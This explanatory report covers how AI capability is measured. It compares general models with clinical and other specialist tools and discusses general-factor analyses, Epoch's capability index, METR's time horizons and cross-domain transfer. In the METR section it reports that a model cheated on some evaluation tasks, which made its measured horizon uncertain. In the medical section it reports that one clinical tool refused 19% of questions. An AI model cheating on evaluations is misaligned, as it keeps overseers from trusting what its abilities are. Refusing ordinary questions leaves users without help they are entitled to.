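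*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, commercial tools that answer doctors' clinical questions, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The comparison used 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria, and the general models did better. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models.

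The journal's *Peer Review File* shows why the paper was revised so heavily. One reviewer complained that OpenAI had created HealthBench, and that one OpenAI model had graded the answers while another had come top. The general models might also have seen both tests in training, since the questions are public. The researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but used programming interfaces for the general models, a difference that may have affected the answers. No doctor had judged any of the answers.

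A second reviewer pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which the study compared with general models, are themselves built around language models. Their makers don't disclose how they built the products, so outsiders can't tell whether a poor answer came from the specialisation or from an older underlying model.

Vishwanath and colleagues changed the title, removed claims about the tools' market share and replaced the single grader with a panel of models from three companies. Most importantly, they added a test using 100 questions that clinicians had asked a private GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Because the system was private, no model could have seen the questions in training. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between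 3.52 and 3.62, Google's free AI summaries of search results 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17.

All twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools, although their scores for individual answers often differed by a point. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions. OpenEvidence got its lowest score for clarity, so Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. That seems too generous, because twelve of the doctors' optional notes on poor answers from OpenEvidence mentioned missing safety information, compared with four for GPT-5.2.

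OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company accused the researchers of failing to disclose that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests properly. The accusation is a reason to want an independent replication, but it doesn't explain why twelve doctors who didn't know which system they were rating reached the same ranking.

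A second study soon found the opposite. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. They measured each system by its

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

which runs from −100% to 100%. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored about 25%, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2% each, and GPT-5.5 −21%. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, sources and ease of checking. But the company supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed it. The lead was smaller among doctors who did not use OpenEvidence, though it did not disappear.

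In each study, the winner was the kind of system that doctors had originally asked the questions. Doctors may take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a doctor who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up details such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagreed about HealthBench, where the main difference was in the grading. Vishwanath and colleagues had AI models score each answer against fixed criteria, while Feng and colleagues had specialists choose between two answers. Doctors' choices are probably closer to what matters in practice, so the HealthBench evidence somewhat favours OpenEvidence.

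Specialised tools also do better on NOHARM, a test of medical safety. The test, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. In the first version, from December 2025, a specialised system only very narrowly beat the best general model, according to one of Vishwanath's reviewers. In a 2026 revision, four clinical tools did better as a group than the four best general models. Across all the systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Most severe errors came from leaving out something important.

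Some of the clinical tools' lead may come from better instructions. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to give complete recommendations, the general models' answers improved but the clinical tools' answers got worse. Wu and colleagues suspect the tools already contain carefully written instructions. The clinical tools still led in every version of the test, even though general models did the grading and might have scored answers like their own more highly.

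Fine-tuned medical models have a more mixed record. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most did no better than several general models. The exception was Google's MedGemma-27B, which often came second. The researchers warn that some of the medical models were older or smaller, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is useless, but it suggests that a few years of medical fine-tuning can lose its value when a much stronger general model appears.

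Exam questions can no longer separate the best systems. OpenEvidence's newer model Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly in the company's own MedQA test, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, according to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. The difference is two questions. None of this research has shown that patients do better when their doctors use one kind of system rather than the other.

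### Where specialised systems still lead

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the shape from the chain. It first collects similar chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together as the chains evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the other. The network combines many such clues with patterns from known structures to calculate where each atom should be. AlphaFold 3 extended the method in 2024 to proteins bound to DNA, drugs and other molecules. A chatbot can explain one of these structures, and an agent can run AlphaFold, but the specialised network still makes the prediction.

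Weather forecasting is a similar case. GraphCast, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts its state six hours from now. It then uses its own predictions as input to forecast ten days ahead. Its developers trained it on 39 years of weather records. It was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures than the leading conventional forecast, a physics simulation run on a supercomputer. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The comparison did not include a language model. A single state of the atmosphere at GraphCast's resolution contains more than 235 million numbers, far too many to type into a chatbot.

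General models have remained far behind specialised engines at chess, even though the internet is full of games and commentary they can be trained on. OpenAI's o3 won an exhibition tournament for language models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Newer models are probably much better, but the chess engine Stockfish, running on an ordinary laptop, plays far better than any human.

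Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to play chess very well, so the architecture is not the obstacle for general models. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained one on ten million games that Stockfish had analysed, and it reached grandmaster level in fast games against people without searching ahead. Developers of general models could presumably devote as much training to chess, but they have little reason to when a free program already plays better.

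A self-driving car has to react within a fraction of a second using an onboard computer, so a model that takes a minute to respond from a distant data centre is no use for steering. In 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model fine-tuned from Gemini that could turn camera images into a planned route through traffic. Waymo acknowledged that EMMA could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors and needed a lot of computation. General models may therefore be used in cars mainly as the starting point for specialised ones.

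### Why cost often favours a specialist

A specialised system can be worth using even if a general model is just as good. Suppose a company processes invoices. A general model costs c_g per page, a small specialised model costs c_s per page, and it costs F to develop the small one. The specialist is cheaper once the number of pages exceeds

N = F / (c_g − c_s)

If the specialist costs $50,000 to develop and a twentieth of a cent per page to run, and the general model costs one cent per page, the company breaks even after about 5.3 million pages. A large bank could process that many quickly, but a dentist's office never would. If the general model's price fell to a fifth of a cent per page, the company would need more than 33 million pages to break even.

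In October 2025 the Chinese company Baidu released PaddleOCR-VL, a small specialised model that turns scanned pages into text, tables and formulas. It has 0.9 billion weights, few enough to run on modest hardware, and at the time it scored higher than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a standard test of this task. General models have improved a great deal since then and may have caught up in accuracy, but PaddleOCR-VL's smaller size is a more lasting advantage.

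MedGemma offers similar savings in medicine. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma outperformed much larger general models on medical image tasks. The most expensive model in the comparison cost 500 times as much to run as MedGemma's smallest version, which has 4 billion weights. On non-medical tests, MedGemma was only slightly worse than an ordinary general model of its size.

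### What explains the pattern?

General models have done best in fields where people write their knowledge down. Mathematical papers, computer code and medical textbooks are text, so a general model can learn from most of the material available to a specialist. Protein structures and atmospheric measurements are mostly numbers in special formats, which language models don't usually learn from in bulk. This fits the theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues that a specialist can keep a large advantage over an ideal general learner only if it has more information. OpenEvidence and UpToDate also have some extra information, because they can draw on curated medical sources when they answer.

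Automatic feedback also matters, because it lets developers reward a general model for correct programs and proofs millions of times. Medicine has no check that is as easy and reliable, which is one reason two careful studies can disagree about who gave better advice. But good feedback doesn't by itself favour general models. Chess results and weather forecasts are also easy to check, and specialised systems have made excellent use of both. Feedback lets both kinds of model improve quickly, and developers of general models direct their computing power to areas where many customers will benefit.

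Differences in the models' ages complicate several of the comparisons. o3 was newer than o1-ioi, and leading AI companies update their general models more often than most makers of medical software update their products. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect the current pace of investment, and that specialisation could become more valuable if progress in general models slowed. For now, companies that build on a general model can limit how far they fall behind by switching whenever a better one appears. A company that trained its own medical model from scratch would find it much harder to keep up.

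A general agent can also run AlphaFold as a tool, just as it can use Stockfish to choose a chess move. AlphaFold's lead over general models is therefore little reassurance to people who worry about general AI.

General models have also advanced fastest in fields such as programming, which matters a lot for the race because AI research and hacking both depend on it. A general model that forecasts the weather badly could still speed up an AI company's work, which GraphCast could not do.

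### The bitter lesson

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The general methods he meant were search and learning, and his examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field had tried to build in what they knew, such as the strategy of good players or the structure of the vocal tract. This worked for a while and satisfied the researchers, but programs that relied on more computing power eventually did better. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' expertise turned out to matter so little.

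o1-ioi is a good illustration. Its engineers carefully designed a way to test and select programs, and within months o3 had learned to do much of this for itself. AlphaFold's development partly fits as well. AlphaFold 2 contained special machinery for the geometry of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 replaced much of it with a more generic method that places the atoms directly.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes a claim about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system, as AlphaZero's did. It doesn't predict that one model trained on everything would beat all specialists, though people often cite it as if it did. Someone who accepts his argument could just as well train one large network for proteins and another for the weather.

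Sutton also doesn't say when general methods will overtake specialised ones, so a hospital that needs a tool this year can reasonably choose a specialised one that will be obsolete in three years. He doesn't claim that the method that eventually wins will be the cheapest for every job. His argument assumes that computing power keeps getting cheaper, and it doesn't help much where the scarce resource is data, such as records of rare diseases.

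Sutton himself is not convinced that language models are the winning general method. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, those systems could eventually replace today's general models, just as these models replaced hand-built systems.

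## Do AI abilities fall on a single scale?

Forecasters often place all AI models on a single scale of capability. This makes sense only if a model that is better at one kind of task tends to be better at most others. That is largely true of language models. A model that leads in mathematics is usually near the top in programming and biology too, and one number per model reproduces most benchmark scores fairly well. But that number is much less useful for comparing models with people, and it isn't enough on its own to tell whether progress is speeding up.

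### How researchers find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single ability, which he called g, contributed to performance on all of the tests. Researchers measure how two sets of scores are related with a correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises.

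Principal component analysis summarizes a table of correlations between tests. It puts all the tests on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across test-takers, called the first principal component. Next, it finds the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and it continues until there are as many components as tests.

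Suppose a large group of models has taken four benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8. The first component then gives the benchmarks equal weight and explains

(1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 85%

of the variation. The 1 is a benchmark's correlation with itself, and the three 0.8s are its correlations with the others. The remaining components explain 5% each, so someone who replaced each model's four scores with one number would lose little.

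Even if the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain 25% of the variation, because there are only four of them. In a small sample, chance raises this figure. Researchers therefore often use "parallel analysis". They generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components in the real data that are larger than those the random tables usually produce. Many studies instead use factor analysis, a related method that models only the variation the tests share, so percentages from different studies are not strictly comparable.

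### A summary is not a cause

A component is a weighted sum of scores, and calculating one doesn't show that a single ability produced them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a real capacity that would explain the pattern. Psychologists agree that the pattern exists but have argued for more than a century about whether the capacity does.

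Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each benchmark draws equally on 80 of them, picked at random. Two benchmarks will have about 64 abilities in common, and their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. This is the correlation in the example above, so a first component that explains 85% of the variation could come from one general ability or from 100 unrelated ones.

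In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose setting aside the question of why scores on different tasks move together. They would instead measure how well and how reliably a model performs across a wide range of tasks, without assuming that some inner "intelligence" explains its performance. That is enough to describe an existing model. But a forecaster who wants to know whether the next gain in mathematics will bring gains elsewhere also needs to know why the scores move together, and in particular whether skill carries over between fields.

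### The evidence for one scale

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one, which explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the tests rewarded acquired knowledge much more than the ability to solve new problems. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a different kind of test, attributes such differences mainly to changes in the models studied and to narrow sets of benchmarks.

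A larger set of recent results supports a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, every benchmark was strongly related to it, and parallel analysis did not support a second.

Epoch AI used a simpler method, comparing only the order in which two benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. Pairs of benchmarks from the same field and pairs from different fields had medians of 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch AI's account is inconsistent about which is which. Either way the gap is small, so a model's rank in programming predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as one mathematics test predicts another. However, some pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, and the models were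 not a random sample.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned this pattern into a widely used measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare models even if they share no benchmarks. Models released years apart may have none in common, because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and developers rarely run new benchmarks on old models. The method comes from educational testing, where schools need to compare pupils who sat different exams.

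The method gives each model m one capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit below scores only 12%. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit a table of real scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, using other models whose scores link their tests.

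The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, and Google DeepMind funded the original research. The current version uses Bayesian statistics to give each score an uncertainty range. GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, with a 90% range of 159 to 166.

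*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that capability had risen in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation used neither release dates nor computing power. This supports the index, because a meaningless number would probably not follow such a simple trend. But the formula allows each model only one capability, so it would produce a single scale even if models had several distinct abilities. The better evidence is that the predicted scores are usually close to the real ones.

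### The evidence for more than one dimension

Krakauer's title refers to a general factor that grew and then weakened. He divided models into four periods and analysed their scores on the same four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
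| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, developers at first used the same method, training larger networks on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Their methods then diverged. Reasoning models became better than others at hard mathematics and science, and the general factor explained somewhat less of the variation in models' scores.

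The drop to 64% comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. Even with seven models, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.95. By late 2024, leading models were also scoring close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them may have been mostly noise, which lowers correlations. No second component passed parallel analysis in any group large enough for the test. Krakauer says the apparent second dimension needs more data.

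He also argues that models trade some skills against others. When he removed the first component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. That average would be nearly the same without any trade-offs. Subtracting the common part from five equally correlated benchmarks leaves remainders that correlate at −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, because a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. But the remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and short programs at 0.53, which suggests two smaller clusters of skills beneath the general factor.

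In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analysed newer and more varied benchmarks, filling in missing results with estimates from similar models. The first component explained only about half the variation in scores. The second, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", was high for models that did well at agent tasks, such as using a desktop computer, but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

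The statistical support for Claudiness is borderline, but the pattern fits Anthropic's aim of making Claude excellent at coding and agent work. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that the strength in software had persisted across most generations. The weakness in mathematics had nearly gone in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics scores were within one point of their general scores. A developer can therefore shift a model's profile quite quickly by changing its priorities. A company that concentrated on software could be closer to automated research than its models' general scores suggest.

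Other researchers have extended the index to four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering. Their version is much better than a single scale at predicting scores that were not used to fit it. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Estimates of the legacy ability also depend mostly on old benchmarks that nobody has run on frontier models. The extension is good evidence that a single scale leaves something out, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four abilities.

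How researchers express the scores also affects how many factors they find. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 language tasks and at first found one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor seemed partly to reflect model size. When Kearns included size in the analysis and stretched the scores near 0% and 100%, two large factors appeared instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. Nearly the same two appeared when Kearns stretched the scores but left size out, so the stretching probably caused most of the change.

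### Why the scale may look neater than it is

In a study of children aged five to fifteen, arithmetic, vocabulary and shoe size would all be correlated, because older children have more of each. Studies that mix old and new models have a similar problem, because newer models tend to score higher across benchmarks. Krakauer tried to correct for this by calculating how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The average correlation between the five benchmarks was then 0.71. The formula from the worked example puts the first component's share of the variance at (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or 77%. Krakauer found the same share, down from 90% before the correction, so most of the general factor remains after the time trend is removed.

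Even among models released in the same month, large ones tend to be better than small ones at nearly everything. In Kearns's data, controlling for size reduced the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The effect of size is a distortion for someone looking for an inner "intelligence", but it is more relevant to a forecaster, because a resource that improves almost every ability is a practical reason to expect general progress.

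Models also resemble one another because their developers train them on overlapping text from the internet and compete on the same well-known tests. If every company buys thousands of mathematics problems in the same year, their models will improve at mathematics at the same time as they improve at whatever else the companies are working on. The benchmarks also don't represent human work as a whole, since most have answers that software can check and many concern mathematics, programming or science. Tests of caring for patients, negotiating and repairing boilers might give quite different results.

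The correlations depend just as much on which systems are tested. Stockfish can't answer biology exam questions, so it never enters these datasets. If researchers added it along with a chess test, it would come first in chess and last on everything else, and a few more such specialists would weaken the correlations considerably. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The evidence for a single scale therefore covers only general-purpose language models.

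The ADeLe Team also point out that factor analysis works on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that they all have or all lack. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues. That ability would explain none of the variation between them, although lacking it might be what stops both from doing a job.

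The team instead chooses the abilities in advance. Their system, ADeLe, rates how heavily each question depends on 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. It then builds a profile of each model by estimating the level of demand the model can handle for each ability. The researchers tested the profiles on unfamiliar kinds of task by pairing a question that a model got right with one it got wrong. Across the 15 models they studied, ADeLe gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success in 73% to 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models all date from January 2025 or earlier, so their profiles are long out of date, but the method can reveal a weakness that all models share.

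### Why models still look jagged beside people

Researchers call AI "jagged" when it beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. Language models can be jagged even if only one to three abilities underlie their scores, because researchers find the general factor by comparing models with each other and jaggedness by comparing models with people. The ADeLe Team, however, think the two beliefs are inconsistent.

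Three AI models might score 60%, 75% and 90% on a test of graduate-level science, and 20%, 35% and 50% on a test of simple visual puzzles. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single number for each model is enough to give its scores on both tests. A typical adult might score 30% on the science and 95% on the puzzles. That person doesn't fit anywhere on the models' scale, because they score far below the weakest model on the science and far above the strongest on the puzzles.

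*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, explains the pattern by similarity within each group. Human brains are much alike, and so are language models. Each group therefore has its own scale, but the two scales are only loosely related. Calling AI abilities "jagged" assumes that the human profile is the smooth one. The essay suggests that a bat studying people would find their eyesight impressive but their echolocation very poor.

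Haznitrama and colleagues found a real example with tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens them one at a time, trying not to repeat a search. Once the player finds it, another is hidden in a new box. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures, and nearly 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The AI models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same boxes, even though the pictures already gave it that information.

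Eight of the ten models showed little or no tendency to struggle on the tests that people found hard, or showed the opposite tendency. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. Models' strengths and weaknesses may become more like people's as models improve, but ten models and eleven volunteers are too few to establish a trend.

### METR's time horizon

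METR's time horizon, which forecasters use to estimate when AI will automate coding, is another attempt to express ability as one number. It has the advantage of a familiar unit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve of the form

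P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and α controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h were two hours and α were 1, the agent would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

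Even among software tasks of similar length, GPT-5's ability was uneven. It had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ability varies far more between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about seven minutes in a field two orders of magnitude behind.

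The most recent horizons are hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about twelve. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The newer models of late 2026 are presumably even further beyond what these tasks can measure.

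Results near the limit also depend more on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction that reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. That change hardly matters if the horizon doubles every few months, but it does matter whether the horizon is 11 or 270 hours. The choice of tasks is a deeper problem, because it determines what the horizon measures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that changing the tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

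### The problem of unequal units

No measure of AI capability has units that are known to be equal, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Temperature does have equal units, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. A model that scores 60% on a mathematics test did better than one that scored 40%, but that doesn't make it 50% better at mathematics. A rise from 40% to 60% also isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 60% to 80%.

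Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay objects that the formula makes the steps equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula treats rises from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% as equal gains in capability. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and make those gains unequal. Epoch AI also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data would still give the order of the models, but the gaps between them could be almost any size.

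The time horizon is measured in real units of time, but these may not be equal units of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same amount of ability, that one update would have added more than all previous AI research, which few people would accept. The essay suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady growth in ability.

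The two measures largely show the same progress on different scales. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If the conversion still holds, the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year (2^(14/5)). The same progress looks steady on a graph of the ECI and explosive on a graph of the time horizon, so the shape of the curve is not evidence for either description.

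### What this means for forecasts

Claims that AI progress is accelerating depend on a scale whose units are equal throughout. The ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, which could mean that progress became more than twice as fast, as the figures suggest, or that the scale tilted in favour of reasoning models. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models are strong. METR's measure sped up at a similar date, close to the point where its tasks change from very short to longer ones, and the longer tasks may separate good models from mediocre ones more sharply. According to the essay, the two measures may have the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker support for a real acceleration than it looks, though this explanation is far from proven.

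The same caution applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which also rests on the slope of an index. If a point on the index became easier to gain over those years, part of the speed-up would be an artefact. METR's interviews with staff provide evidence that doesn't depend on the index's units. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software can't show which field has improved faster over the long run, because Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as its general index.

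Forecasting when AI will reach a given score requires only a scale on which the past trend was stable. If the frontier's ECI was 162 in June 2026 and continues to rise by 14 points a year, it will reach 176 in June 2027. That prediction can be tested even if the points are not equal amounts of ability. It is harder to decide which score corresponds to an event people care about. Nobody knows what ECI a model would need to replace an AI researcher, much as the AI Futures Project could not say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

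An average score is an especially poor guide to when AI will be able to do nearly everything. If the bottleneck argument is right, the tasks that hold back automation longest are the ones AI is worst at, and a general index can keep rising while AI barely improves at those tasks. Forecasters would learn more about the timing from tracking AI's weakest important abilities than from extrapolating its average.

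## Does skill learned in one field carry over to others?

Language models' scores tend to rise together across fields, and there are two explanations for this, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers pay for all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

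In current models, skill seems to carry over partially. Training in one field often improves performance in mathematics, programming and science, but it helps much less with unfamiliar kinds of puzzles and can make a model worse at other tasks.

### Why scores look alike in both worlds

Suppose a developer spends one unit of effort on each of N fields. Each unit raises the model's skill in its own field by 1 and in every other field by t. Then

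gain in a field the developer trained on = 1 + (N − 1)t

gain in a field the developer ignored = Nt

In a fully contingent world t is 0, and in a fully deep one it is 1. In both, a rival that spends twice as much gains twice as much in every field it trains its model on, so the model's scores rise together and a statistician finds one general factor. The worlds differ only in the fields the model was not trained on, where it gains nothing if t is 0 and as much as in the trained fields if t is 1.

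Even a small t could matter a great deal. If t is 0.1 and the developer trains on ten fields, the model gains 1.9 in each of them and 1 in an ignored field. With 100 fields, the gains are 10.9 and 10. A developer that trained on enough separate fields could therefore end up with something close to a deep world. But real carry-over varies from one pair of fields to another, and it probably doesn't simply add up.

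In AI, skill has carried over to other tasks at some times and not at others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks at once.

If skill carries over between fields, forecasters could extrapolate a general capability index and expect neglected fields to improve too. If it doesn't, they would need to know which improvements developers were paying for. Epoch AI expects broad progress to continue even then, but only while investment keeps growing, because developers would have to pay for every improvement.

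The value of a lead also depends on t. In a deep world, the leading company would be ahead in every field, including military skills it had never trained for, which is what the strategists fear. In a contingent world, a rival could overtake it in one field by spending more there. The feedback argument doesn't require a deep world, but in a contingent one, going from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is good at everything would take longer and cost more.

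### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can estimate how well skill transfers between fields by training a model in one field and testing it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. Most models that did well in mathematics had not improved to a similar degree in other fields. Transfer seemed to depend more on the training method than on the size of the model.

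To check this, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning, copying correct solutions written by a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

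| Type of task | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Language tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

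Reinforcement learning and copying another model's solutions both taught the model mathematics, but copying more than halved its score on language tasks. Huan and colleagues found that copying changed the probabilities of many words, including ones irrelevant to the task, while reinforcement learning mostly affected words that structure an argument, such as "but" and "so". This makes sense because reinforcement learning picks out good answers from those the model already produces, while copying trains it to imitate another model's whole way of writing.

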